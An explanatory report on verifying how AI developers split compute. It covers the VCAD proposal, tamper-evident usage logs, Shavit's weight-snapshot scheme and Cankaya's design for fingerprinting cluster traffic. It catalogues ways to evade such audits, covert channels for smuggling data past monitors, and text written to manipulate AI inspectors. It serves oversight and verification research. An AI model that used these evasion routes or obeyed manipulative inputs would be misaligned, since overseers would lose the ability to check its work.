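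Conversion noticeably changes the percentages. If this company simply added up its chip-hours, capabilities R&D would come to 60 percent and customers to 25 percent. Companies also have some choice in setting the ratios. A GB200 is a package of two AI chips and a processor, so the log has to make clear whether an hour on it counts once or twice. The right ratio between two chips can also depend on the task. Nvidia's H200 has the same top speed as the H100 but reads its memory about 1.4 times as fast, and memory speed often determines how quickly a chip can serve customers. A company could shift its percentages by picking the convenient ratio, so Dean and Larsen want the ratios in the published report.

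Idle compute includes spare chips kept ready in case others fail, machines that are down, and new racks that haven't started work. The simplest way to estimate it is to multiply the number of chips by the hours in the period and subtract the chip-hours recorded in the log. An auditor should be suspicious of a number calculated this way, because any job missing from the log will look like idle time.

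The report might appear every two weeks. It would give the percentages and ratios, the method, the likely error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve.

VCAD by itself slows nothing down. In a second step, Dean and Larsen would have companies move compute out of capabilities R&D.

| Category | Example now | Example after reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
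| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The small remainder in each column is customer traffic that feeds into capabilities. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (runaway progress in which AI systems improve their own successors) by a year. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place.

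A percentage cap can also lose its effect as a company grows. Anthropic's spending on compute rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, or 3.8 times, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). If a company cut its capabilities share from 66 to 20 percent and then grew at that rate, its capabilities spending would return to its earlier level within 11 months. The delay would still be real, because without the cut the company would be spending more than three times as much on capabilities. But readers need to know total compute as well as the shares, or they could mistake a smaller share for a smaller effort.

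### Deciding what counts as capabilities research

Dean and Larsen count any compute that improves capabilities, even if the same work also improves safety. This clearly covers training more capable models, experiments with algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, and any internal use of models that helps with these. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give, but they think the exact line doesn't matter much as long as a company can't get large capability gains from compute it has labelled as something else.

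Some jobs are hard to place:

- A company trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers developed this technique partly to make AI systems do what people intend, and it then helped to turn language models into products such as ChatGPT. Under the broad rule, the job counts as capabilities research.
- The job by "rlopez" in the sample log ran a program named evals.py on what look like practice tasks for AI agents. If the job tests whether a model will help an attacker, it is safety research. If the company later trains its next model on the same tasks, the job has contributed to capabilities, but nobody could have known that from the log on the day it ran.
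- An engineer rewrites the inference software so that each chip can answer 20 percent more customers. This looks like product work, but internal research agents run on the same software and get 20 percent more done. The rewrite might take a few hundred GPU-hours, so a measure of compute hardly registers it wherever the company puts it.

Casper and colleagues faced a similar problem when they worked out how to account for the compute behind a single model. They wanted rules that companies could apply in practice, that were hard to game, and that didn't discourage work on reducing risks. Their rule on abandoned branches applies here too, because a failed experiment still helps researchers decide what to try next and so belongs under capabilities. They exempt only work done purely to reduce risks, so mixed jobs would also fall under capabilities, as they do for Dean and Larsen.

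Casper and colleagues count the compute used for one model, perhaps over several years and several companies. A VCAD report covers one company for two weeks, so nobody has to decide which future model an experiment served. But if a company trains on answers from a rival's model, its log won't include the work done on the rival's chips, whereas Casper and colleagues would count that teacher model.

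Under a 15 percent cap, the broad rule would also make safety research with useful side effects compete with training runs for the same allowance, and a company might well drop the safety research. Casper and colleagues wanted to avoid this kind of discouragement. A narrower rule would protect this research, but it would give companies a reason to describe ordinary research as safety work.

As one public check on these decisions, each report would describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random with greater weight given to projects that use more compute. If 10 percent of the compute in this category belonged under capabilities, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96 percent of the time. At 2 percent, the chance falls to about 45 percent per report but reaches 91 percent over four reports. The sampling helps only if the descriptions are honest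 and detailed enough for a reader to recognise the mistake.

An earlier proposal, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, warned that rules based on risk assessments are subjective, so a malicious or incompetent government could do more damage with them. Counting GPU-hours avoids most of that problem, but some of it remains because separating capabilities research from other research requires judgment.

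### When nobody can read the customer's data

Under zero data retention, a developer promises not to keep a customer's prompts and answers. Banks, hospitals and law firms often want this. Dean and Larsen's log would still include the account, the model, the chips and the number of tokens for such customers, so an auditor could tell how much compute they used but not what they used it for. The purpose matters because a customer's account could be used to do AI research for the developer.

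Developers have been extending this kind of privacy to their best models. In August, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reported in *OpenAI Unveils Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models, Previews Privacy-Preserving Safety System* that OpenAI would offer it to eligible customers. Anthropic, by contrast, had announced in June that it would keep all data from its Mythos and Fable models for 30 days to catch cyberattacks. Customers objected. According to Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, the company responded in November with a system that lets business customers keep the data for those 30 days in their own cloud storage and hold the encryption keys.

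The cloud provider runs Anthropic's software, which periodically scans the stored data for signs of an attack. If it finds any, the customer receives an alert with details. Anthropic also receives one but can't open the conversations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) adds that the case file for the customer's security team contains no prompts or answers, and that the cloud provider's staff can't read the data either.

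An auditor couldn't read it under these rules. But the system shows that software can examine private conversations and pass on only a conclusion. A similar program could estimate what share of a customer's traffic was AI research and give the auditor only that number. Customers would have to agree to a second use of their data, and the auditor would need a way to test the classifier. OpenAI's plans could make this harder. Metz writes that the company is testing private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from OpenAI even while its models process them.

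This gap would grow as pacing took effect. In Dean and Larsen's example, the share of compute that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. If half of that compute served customers with zero data retention, nobody could read the content behind about a quarter of the company's compute, which is more than the 20 percent left for capabilities.

The log would omit Bedrock's records, which developers can't see. According to Help Net Security, data from the Google-managed version of Claude also stays in Google's systems. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) write in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that more than 40 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An auditor would need matching records from those companies, at least for the services they run themselves.

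### What 6 percent error would mean

Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version of VCAD is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company has little reason to falsify its figures when they have no consequences. A binding cap on compute for capabilities work would give it a reason, because GPU-hours misreported as other work would not count toward the cap.

Dean and Larsen list seven kinds of attack. Five affect the step from the chips to the log, leaving entries missing or wrong, and two affect the step from the log to the published figure. They are especially worried about work done on compute outside the company and about capabilities research under another label. Both can happen without anyone intending to deceive. If a research team's budget depends on a label, its members may sincerely come to believe the favourable one is right. Dean and Larsen want the company to state explicitly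 in each report that it isn't doing either kind of work. They also expect some risk from executives who lie and from staff who conspire without the leadership's knowledge.

They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if a company had strong reasons to cheat. The figure comes from their reasoning about attacks and defences, and no developer has published a trial that would test it.

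How reassuring it is depends on the quantity it refers to. If the error is 6 percent of the reported capabilities share, a company that reports 15 percent could be using 15.9, and the audit would be excellent. If it is 6 percent of the company's total compute, the same company could be using 21 percent, or 40 percent more than it reported. At the company with 100 million H100-hours per fortnight, that would leave six million hours unexplained. At the speeds assumed earlier for the sample job, they would amount to

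$$6 \times 10^{6} \times 3{,}600 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \approx 8.6 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

In about 23 weeks, the hidden work could add up to the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP that the US export rule used as its threshold.

Even on this second reading, the audit would be precise enough to confirm a large change, since a fall from 66 to 20 percent is much larger than an error of six points. But it would be too imprecise to enforce a 15 percent cap strictly, so a regulator would have to set the cap lower than it wanted or accept some overshoot.

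A rival state would want more than accurate totals. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* assumes that the two sides are states with the most advanced hacking abilities in the world, and argues that the fraction of compute spent on training is weak evidence of whether particular jobs broke the rules. It calls for evidence about each workload that nobody can replace later. A VCAD database does contain each workload, but the developer writes the entries, and Dean and Larsen's auditor has to find out whether they are true.

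Larsen and Dean say they published quickly because of the urgency and aren't very confident in any particular detail. That is a good reason to try the basic version soon, while no cap applies. The companies could learn which records they lack, and auditors could measure how often honest staff disagree about a label. If two careful teams sorted the same jobs and got results ten percentage points apart, 6 percent would be unachievable no matter how well the auditor guarded against cheating.

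### Has any developer agreed to try it?

No frontier developer appears to have agreed so far. Amodei published his proposals for legislation on 30 November, 13 days after Dean and Larsen's procedure came out. None of the five proposals Common Dreams lists would require a company to report how it divides its compute, although the proposed waiting period for new models would be hard to enforce without such a report.

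Anthropic has come closest to such disclosure, in the filing for its stock market listing. Tom's Hardware calculated from the filing that serving customers took at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use took at least 66 percent. These shares are close to those in Dean and Larsen's example, but they are based on dollars, are partly estimated, and don't separate safety research from capabilities research. Anthropic described its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and didn't disclose how it decides the split. It also didn't disclose the proportions of the four chip families it uses, so outsiders can't convert the dollars into H100-hours.

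An outside group, METR, has already reached a conclusion about compute using some of the data that Anthropic doesn't publish. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's report on Anthropic, in which METR says it could "confidently determine" that faster growth in training compute did not cause the company's acceleration in late 2025. METR was answering a narrower question than a VCAD auditor would, and readers can't repeat its analysis.

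If a company did agree, the consequences of a false report would depend on where the report was published. Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, although the fines for violating it are small. They want the report to carry real liability as soon as possible, for example by moving it to the company's financial disclosures or putting it under a stricter regulation. They expect liability would also lead to more checking inside the company, because a chief executive and board who are liable for a number will want to be sure it is right.

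This route is open to Anthropic now that it is a listed company. Strauss and O'Reilly call its filing the first largely audited look into a leading AI company's finances, and expect it to set a precedent for others. They want the US securities regulator to request more information about Anthropic's dealings with its compute suppliers. An auditor could use the same information to check how many chips the log should cover. OpenAI won't list its shares this year, according to Tom's Hardware, so investors can't yet demand the same from it.

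## How a usage log is made hard to falsify

An auditor needs to know that no one has altered a developer's usage log since its entries were recorded. An ordinary scheduler doesn't guarantee this. Slurm, for example, keeps its job records in a standard database, where an administrator employed by the company under audit can change or delete a row without leaving a trace in the records themselves.

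Cloud logs are somewhat harder to falsify. AWS's CloudTrail records actions in a customer's account, such as who started which machine, and delivers the log files to storage that the customer controls and can wipe. The customer can also turn on hourly summaries, signed by AWS, that each contain hashes of the log files and a link to the previous summary, so later edits can be detected. The customer can't alter or delete the provider's billing records, but these show only how many machines it rented, not what ran on them.

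A developer can protect its own job records in much the same way, with hashes and signatures.

### Linking the records

The simplest method is a hash chain. Whenever a record comes in, a program hashes it and combines the result with the hash of everything before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, H(r_i))$$

Here $r_i$ is record number $i$, and $H$ is a hash function with a 32-byte output. If someone alters record 500, $h_{500}$ changes, and so does every hash after it.

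A dishonest administrator could change a record and recompute the whole chain, which takes an ordinary computer seconds for a million records. The chain therefore does not protect against this until someone outside the company has a copy of the latest hash. After that, changing any earlier record would produce a hash that doesn't match the 32-byte copy.

Chains are clumsy to audit, though. If the log holds 2<sup>20</sup> job records (1,048,576) and the auditor wants to check the oldest, the developer has to hand over a hash for every later record, about 34 MB, to prove that this single record is in the log.

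A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, needs far less data. A program hashes each record, hashes the results in pairs, and keeps pairing until a single hash remains, which is the root. For four records:

$$a_i = H(r_i), \quad b_1 = H(a_1, a_2), \quad b_2 = H(a_3, a_4), \quad \text{root} = H(b_1, b_2)$$

To prove that $r_3$ is in the log, the developer gives the auditor $r_3$, $a_4$ and $b_1$. The auditor hashes $r_3$ to get $a_3$, combines it with $a_4$ to get $b_2$, combines $b_1$ with $b_2$, and compares the result with the root the developer published earlier. Any other record in place of $r_3$ would give a different root.

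Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. For 2<sup>20</sup> records, the proof takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes, instead of the 34 MB needed for the hashes of all the records.

The auditor sees the other jobs only as hashes, but could hash likely job records until one matched $a_4$. The records are easy to guess because a company has a limited number of employees and tends to allocate chips in round numbers. Mixing random data into each record before hashing it prevents this.

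### Publishing the root

At fixed times, say every hour, the developer signs the current root together with the time and the number of records, and publishes the signed root. This limits how long anyone has to disguise a job. For example, a job that starts at 09:30 goes into the 10:00 root, which leaves half an hour. After that, the developer can correct a mistake only by adding a new record that refers to the old one, and the auditor can ask why the correction was made.

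An auditor can also ask for proof that the earlier records have not changed. Suppose the log held exactly 2<sup>20</sup> records in September and had doubled to 2<sup>21</sup> by October. The September root covers the left half of the October tree. The developer supplies the hash of the right half, and the auditor hashes the two together. If the result is the October root, every September record is still there, in the same order. For most other log sizes, the proof takes about 20 hashes instead of one.

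A developer might still keep two logs and show the root of one to the auditor and the root of the other to a regulator, both with valid signatures. Publishing the root where everyone sees the same copy guards against this, as does having the recipients compare the roots they received. Two different signed roots for the same hour are strong evidence of cheating.

These methods are already in wide use. Chrome and Safari accept a website's security certificate only if public logs of this kind have accepted it first, and those logs hold far more entries than any company's list of training jobs.

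A log is also harder to falsify if it gets one entry when a researcher submits a job, with the job's stated purpose, and others when the job starts and stops. If the developer instead writes one record per job, after the job ends, it can choose the label once it knows how the job turned out. Casper and colleagues objected to the same loophole for discarded branches.

### Checking a sample

An unaltered log can still be full of false entries, so the auditor also has to compare records with other evidence, such as the job's code, its output files and what the owner says about it. Nobody can do that for a million jobs. If a fraction $f$ of the records is false and the auditor checks $n$ of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

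$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^n.$$

If 1 percent of the records in a log are false, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, because the chance of missing them all is $0.99^{300}$, or about 0.049. The chance is nearly the same for a log of a billion records as for a log of a million. For the million-record log, the 300 inclusion proofs total only 192 kB.

The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every false record they examine, which is optimistic because falsifiers try to make records look normal. If the auditor recognises a false record only with probability $d$, $f$ in the formula becomes $f \times d$, and the chance of detection drops quickly.

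| Records that are false | Chance of recognising one | Records checked | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 300 | 95% |
| 1% | 50% | 300 | 78% |
| 1% | 10% | 300 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 300 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 3,000 | 95% |

To audit compute use, an auditor should sample GPU-hours at random rather than records. If one falsified training job is logged among a million customer requests, a random sample of 300 records would miss it 99.97 percent of the time. But if that job used 1 percent of the GPU-hours, each random draw from the hours would have a 1 percent chance of picking it, and 300 draws would have a 95 percent chance of picking it at least once.

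The auditor should choose the sample after the developer has published the root, using a random number that neither side controls. A developer that knew the sample in advance could make sure those 300 records were true.

### Shavit's fingerprints

The weights a training job produces contain good evidence about whether the record of that job is true. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) turned this idea into a full scheme for checking whether large training runs follow rules, and much of the later work on verifying compute starts from it. (Chinchilla is a Google DeepMind language model from 2022.) Shavit expected the verifiers to be governments, including rival ones, and assumed that the party being checked will cheat only if it can still appear to comply.

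At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in software) briefly pauses the chip's work, copies the shard of weights in the chip's memory to the developer's storage, and hashes the copy. The firmware then either stores the hash in a part of the chip that only it can write to, or signs the hash and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The timing has to be unpredictable because a developer that knew when the next snapshot was due could swap in harmless weights beforehand.

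A hash of one shard says nothing by itself about what the run was for. The developer therefore has to keep a training transcript, which must contain enough to repeat the run:

- the settings, including the loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) and the random seed that produced the starting weights
- all the training data, in the exact order in which the model saw it
- checkpoints saved along the way, with the training algorithm's running statistics as well as the weights.

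Later, an inspector picks a hash from a chip, and the developer has to produce the shard that matches it and a transcript that leads to that shard. Because training is nearly deterministic and a shard contains millions or billions of values, Shavit considers it plausible, though not proven, that nobody could find a second legitimate-looking run that ends in exactly the same numbers. If so, the developer has to reveal the true run, and the verifier can examine its data and work out how much compute it needed.

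Developers won't want to give an inspector their data and weights, so Shavit proposes running the checks on a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connections. The developer first gives the inspector only hashes of the transcript, then loads the actual files onto the cluster. Only the results of the checks leave it.

The verifier also inspects a random sample of chips in person, confirming each serial number, reading the stored hashes and looking for signs of tampering. Someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's firmware protections and attestations, but this usually damages the chip in ways that are very hard to hide.

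Shavit's estimate of how many chips to inspect uses the sampling formula, solved for the sample size:

$$s \ge \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-q)} \cdot \frac{T_m}{T}, \qquad q = \frac{H}{aTC}\left(1 - e^{-\lambda T_m}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the number of chips to inspect in each period of $T_m$ days, and $p$ is the desired chance of catching the run. The fraction in $q$ is the share of the developer's $C$ chips that the run must have occupied, given that it needed $H$ FLOP over $T$ days and each chip performs $a$ FLOP per day. The term in brackets is the chance that a chip saved at least one snapshot in the period, at an average of $\lambda$ snapshots per day.

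Shavit calculated the following for an owner of 100,000 H100-class chips, given one snapshot per chip every ten days and a 90 percent chance of catching the run.

| Size of the run | Model of about that size | Chips to inspect per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Chinchilla | 13,300 |
| 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | PaLM, a Google model from 2022 | 2,980 |
| 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Chinchilla's recipe with 280 billion weights (projected) | 771 |
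| 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Chinchilla's recipe with one trillion weights (projected) | 60 |

The last row is close to the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP threshold in the US export rule, and 60 inspections a year is manageable. The figures assume that chips always run at top speed. At a more realistic 40 percent of top speed, a hidden run would occupy two and a half times as many chip-days and be easier to find. But the figures count only snapshots taken after a run has passed the limit, so the guarantee applies to runs that reach at least twice the limit.

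Smaller runs are much harder to catch, and most experiments are far smaller than the runs in the table. The developer would also need to keep transcripts for all of these small runs, because an inspector who finds a stray shard can't tell whether it came from a small run or a large one.

### What it takes to check a transcript

Repeating a whole training run would take as much compute as the original, and it wouldn't give exactly the same weights because tiny rounding differences add up. Shavit adapted a less compute-intensive check from earlier research on proof of learning, which aimed to show who had trained a model. The verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training steps up to the next one, and tests whether the result is close enough to the weights recorded there.

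Saving more checkpoints takes more storage but reduces the compute needed to repeat a given number of segments. For the trillion-weight model, each full checkpoint takes up 14 TB. If the developer divides the run into 1,000 segments, the checkpoints take up 14 PB (14,000 TB), and repeating 30 segments uses 3 percent of the original compute. With 10,000 segments, repeating 30 uses 0.3 percent, but the checkpoints take up 140 PB. Shavit thought developers would accept an overhead of 1 percent much more readily than one of 20 percent.

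A forger might need only one false segment, which joins the start of a permitted run to the end of a forbidden one. Checking 30 random segments out of 1,000 would catch the false one 3 percent of the time. The original proof-of-learning scheme used a rule of thumb to choose which segments to check, and by 2023, according to Shavit, other researchers had forged transcripts that evaded it.

A developer could falsify a usage log simply by claiming that a snapshot of trained weights was the random starting point of a run that had hardly begun, or by reporting one long run as a series of short ones, each starting where the last stopped. Shavit would rule out both by requiring every run to start from weights that a known random number generator produces from a short seed, since trained weights have no such seed.

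Protection is stronger if the developer commits to the settings and the order of the data before training starts. It doesn't yet know what the weights will be or when the chips will take snapshots, so it can't tailor a false transcript to fit them. This doesn't work directly for reinforcement learning, which frontier developers now use heavily, because the model generates much of its own training data by attempting tasks during the run. A partial remedy would be to add a hash of each new batch to the Merkle log during training, so that the developer has an hour to invent a batch instead of months.

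In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, also from 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud developed a test based on the fact that a model temporarily does slightly better on examples it has just been trained on. If a transcript claims that a batch of data came just before a checkpoint, the model at that checkpoint should do slightly better on that batch. With this test and a committed random seed, they caught all the proof-of-learning attacks known at the time. Their models were far smaller than today's frontier systems, and a method that catches known attacks may miss new ones. Shavit had already suggested that verifiers keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, so that the developer has to commit to its transcript before it knows what the verifier will try.

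### A false record with a valid proof

These methods show that a record hasn't changed since the developer committed to it, but not that it was true when someone wrote it. If an engineer labels a capabilities experiment "safety research" at 09:30, the entry goes into the 10:00 root like any other, and its inclusion proof will be valid. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data, also doesn't show that the data were accurate to begin with.

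A transcript makes a usage log harder to falsify because it ties the log to weights that a chip actually held. It can expose a developer that trained one model and declared another. It can't show why the developer ran the job, and it protects against false records only on chips with the right firmware. Shavit expected some chips to be exempt, since the same hardware also runs climate models and other work unrelated to AI.

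The commitment still makes lying harder, because the developer must decide what to falsify before it knows which records the auditor will draw. Each false entry must also remain consistent with the code, the checkpoints and whatever employees may say a year later. If the log were editable, the developer could wait to see which records the auditor requested before altering them.

### If someone can forge signatures

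A published root and an attestation both depend on digital signatures, and the US government has warned about weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand future quantum computers. AI companies had privately told the government about previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption systems, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

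In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other agencies said the advances posed no immediate and widespread threat. They did not say which systems the discoveries affect, as The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) points out. So outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses affect signatures.

Quantum computers are an older, public concern, and they threaten some parts of a log much more than others. *Post-Quantum Cryptography for Engineers*, from the internet standards body IETF, explains that a large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, two widely used families of public-key methods. Hash functions face a much lower risk, which longer hashes can usually offset. Doubling the length of the hashes in the million-record log would lengthen an inclusion proof from 640 to 1,280 bytes. The main concern is the signature on the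 root, which may use a vulnerable method, as the RSA signatures on CloudTrail's hourly summaries do.

Forging a signature works only while people still trust the signer's public key, as IETF's *ML-DSA Security Considerations* (2026) explains, whereas a spy can store encrypted files today and decrypt them in ten years. A forger in 2035 could sign a false usage-log root dated September 2026, but couldn't change the copies that auditors saved that month. A developer can protect old roots by entering them in a new log under a stronger signature before the old method fails.

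Attestations are more vulnerable to forgery, because a verifier usually has only the signature to check. Someone who could forge the manufacturer's signature could produce an attestation for a chip that doesn't exist. A developer with a forged firmware signature could install firmware that never takes Shavit's snapshots, and the chip would accept it as genuine. Connolly's IETF draft lists firmware-signing keys among those most at risk.

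These keys are also the hardest to replace. The NSA prioritized firmware signatures and the hardware that anchors a chip's trust because they can be difficult or impossible to upgrade after purchase, according to InfoCom's *Η NSA ζητεί άμεση επιτάχυνση της μετάβασης στη μετακβαντική κρυπτογραφία* (2026). Systems that operators can't fix immediately should be isolated and monitored, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. An AI developer could isolate and monitor a cluster of older chips, but an outside verifier would then have to stop relying on those chips' attestations.

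The obvious replacement is ML-DSA, a US standard for post-quantum signatures whose security depends on mathematical structures called lattices. Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published research, done with unreleased Claude models, on the problems behind ML-DSA. ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the results have no practical consequences for current systems but lower its long-term confidence in the type of lattice ML-DSA uses. A group of independent cryptographers found that the attack would take more computation than known attacks and advised organisations to continue the transition, according to Knodel (2026) in *How to Respond Not if but When*. A US official told reporters that the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery.

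A usage log can avoid depending on lattices by using another US standard, which builds signatures from hashes. The PKI Consortium's *Update on the NIST standardization of additional signature schemes* credits this standard with "solid security". Its signatures are longer, up to about 50 kB each. That would be a nuisance for a busy website, but a log that publishes one root an hour would need only about 1.2 MB a day at most, and its signatures would rely on hashes, as its Merkle tree already does.

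Signature methods have to be chosen earlier for chips, because a buyer may be stuck with them for as long as the chips run. One cryptographer in the review group recommended hybrid schemes, which combine several methods, according to The Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*. If a chip required two different signatures on every attestation, a forger would have to break both. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods. Commercial AI clusters have no such deadline, so a developer that wants its attestations to remain credible has to write the requirement into its chip contracts.

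## The case for measuring a cluster from outside

Hashes and signatures protect a usage log against later changes, but the developer still writes the entries. Shavit's snapshots of the weights depend on the chips' firmware. A rival state would trust neither the log nor the snapshots, but it could put its own instruments on the cables that run in and out of the cluster, record the traffic, and check whether the declared work accounts for all of it.

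Measuring a cluster from outside can work because a computation is little use to anyone until its result leaves the cluster. A developer that secretly trains a model has to deliver the weights, or at least the model's answers, to people outside. If the verifier has a fingerprint of everything that left, it can later pick some of that traffic and ask which declared job produced it.

Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, drafted a full design for this in 2026. The paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, assumes the hardest case, in which two rival states monitor each other's data centers and each colludes with its own companies. Totals are weak evidence between such parties, so the design records enough to identify every job. It is a working draft, published partly so that experts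 can point out its mistakes.

### From a customer's request to a verdict

Suppose a customer's prompt arrives at a pod, a group of a few hundred chips with one monitored connection to everything else. The chips generate an answer and send it back over the same connection. A device called a network tap copies the passing traffic, which travels in small chunks called packets, and hashes the packets in groups. The tap can't distinguish a prompt from a software update, and it sends out only hashes. It leaves out timestamps because their last digits could hide a message, so the developer and the verifier each record when a hash reaches them.

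The developer keeps the data behind the hashes, or a way to regenerate it, and writes a manifest that lists which hashes belong to which job. The verifier now has a commitment to all the traffic without having seen any of it.

Weeks later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link to a sealed room inside the developer's data center. The developer supplies the matching data, the manifest entries and the technical details of the job. The room holds at least three small clusters built from different hardware and software. The developer, the verifier and a third party each trust a different one. Each cluster reassembles the data, checks it against the hashes and the manifest, reruns the job, and compares the new output with the recorded one.

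Rerunning a large model takes fast AI chips, which are too complex for either side to secure fully. Cankaya proposes putting a much simpler computer in charge of them. It passes the job's inputs to the fast chips but withholds the answer that the developer claims to have produced. A compromised chip then has to do the calculation to get the answer right, because it has no copy to repeat.

Next, software in the room checks the job against the rules the two sides have agreed on. Checking whether a model is on an approved list is easy, because each model's weights have their own hash. Deciding whether the model was helping with a forbidden project is harder, and Cankaya would give that task to AI inspectors that read the prompts and answers. One existing protocol of this kind, *Agentic Witnessing*, limits the inspector to four replies: true, false, unsure and error. A known weakness is that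 the party under suspicion supplies everything the inspector reads, and can include text written to manipulate it.

The clusters then compare their verdicts, and the room releases a result only if they agree. If no job broke the rules, the result might contain only the hashes that the verifier asked about. If one did, the result could point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

The response to a failed check depends on the kind of failure. A developer that can't produce data matching a hash has failed outright. If the rerun gives a different output, the developer may have lied about the job, but the technical details could also be wrong or a machine could be faulty, so somebody has to investigate. Disagreement between the clusters also leads to an investigation, and no result leaves the room.

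### What each side has to trust

Cankaya's design avoids any chip that both sides must trust because nobody knows how to prove that a complex chip has no hidden flaws. Researchers have built such a flaw into a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, and the change is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rivals could both trust, but according to Cankaya, they failed with anything more complex than extremely simple chips.

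Instead, each side relies on its own devices and watches what the other side's devices send.

| Part | Who relies on it | What protects the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | The verifier | The developer gets a copy of every hash and recomputes it |
| Gateway that re-sends the hashes with clean timing | The developer | The verifier's device compares what it sent with what the gateway passed on |
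| Computers in the sealed room | Each party relies on its own | No result leaves unless the computers agree |
| Fibre splitters and one-way links | Both | Both sides can inspect them, in a laboratory if necessary |
| Guards, sensors and enclosures | Both | Inspectors from different backgrounds watch one another |

The splitters matter most because they let both sides see the same signal. In the simplest kind, the glass cores of two optical fibres touch, so light from one cable splits between two cables. An inspector with a microscope can confirm that the part contains no electronics.

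All of this depends on physical security. Guards, cameras and sensors would continuously monitor the outer perimeter, the taps' cabling, who enters the data center and which machines they touch. The verifier would also install sensors to detect suspicious radio signals or sound from the servers. These sensors could send the verifier only an alarm. Inspectors would examine a random sample of the optical parts, the sensors and any anti-tamper seals, and check who made each device. Neither side would trust the other's chips, even after inspecting them.

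The system can deter cheating without making it impossible. Assuming that a cheat wants to stay hidden, cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the harm from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If a state values a hidden project at 10 and the harm from exposure at 100, any detection rate above 10 percent should deter it. Those two values are hard to estimate, especially if a government believes that the project would give it a decisive lead.

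A domestic regulator could probably manage with much less equipment, because it and the developer are under the same legal system. If the developer accepts the regulator's equipment, they could use a tap, a stored copy of the traffic and one trusted machine for reruns, and they don't need three independent clusters or a microscope.

### A gateway at the edge of the data center

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, ICML 2026) gives the most detailed plan for the device that takes the fingerprints, called a Secure Gateway Device. The device sits where the data center connects to the outside world, just inside the point where the developer decrypts incoming traffic, so it usually hashes readable data. If the developer also encrypts its internal traffic, the keys are stored so that the verification facility can decrypt the recorded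 traffic later.

Hashing alone isn't enough, because network traffic has many arbitrary details that can carry a message. For example, every connection has a port number, which tells a computer which program the traffic is for. A customer can send one secret bit per request by choosing port 5000 or 5001. At 1,000 requests a second, that adds up to about 10 MB a day.

The gateway overwrites such details with random values and translates them back when the reply arrives. The values have to be random because an outsider who could predict them might hijack the connection. But if one side chose the values, it could hide a message in them, so both sides generate them together through a digital coin flip. Each side commits to a string of bits, and then both reveal their strings. The gateway compares the strings and writes a 1 where the bits differ and a 0 where they match, so 0110 and 1010 give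 1100. Neither side can steer the result, because each had to commit before it saw the other's bits.

The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, since the gaps between packets could carry a message too. Cankaya and colleagues estimated how much a dishonest developer could still send out.

| Hiding place | Estimated capacity | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of words in the model's answers | 40 Mbit/s from 200,000 chips | Exact reruns |
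| Order of packets from different connections | Potentially very high | A fixed order |
| Number of packets in each 10-millisecond window | 19 bits per window, or about 1.9 kbit/s | A fixed number per connection |
| Fake hardware failures that cut answers short | About 1 kbit a day | Screening for suspicious failure rates |

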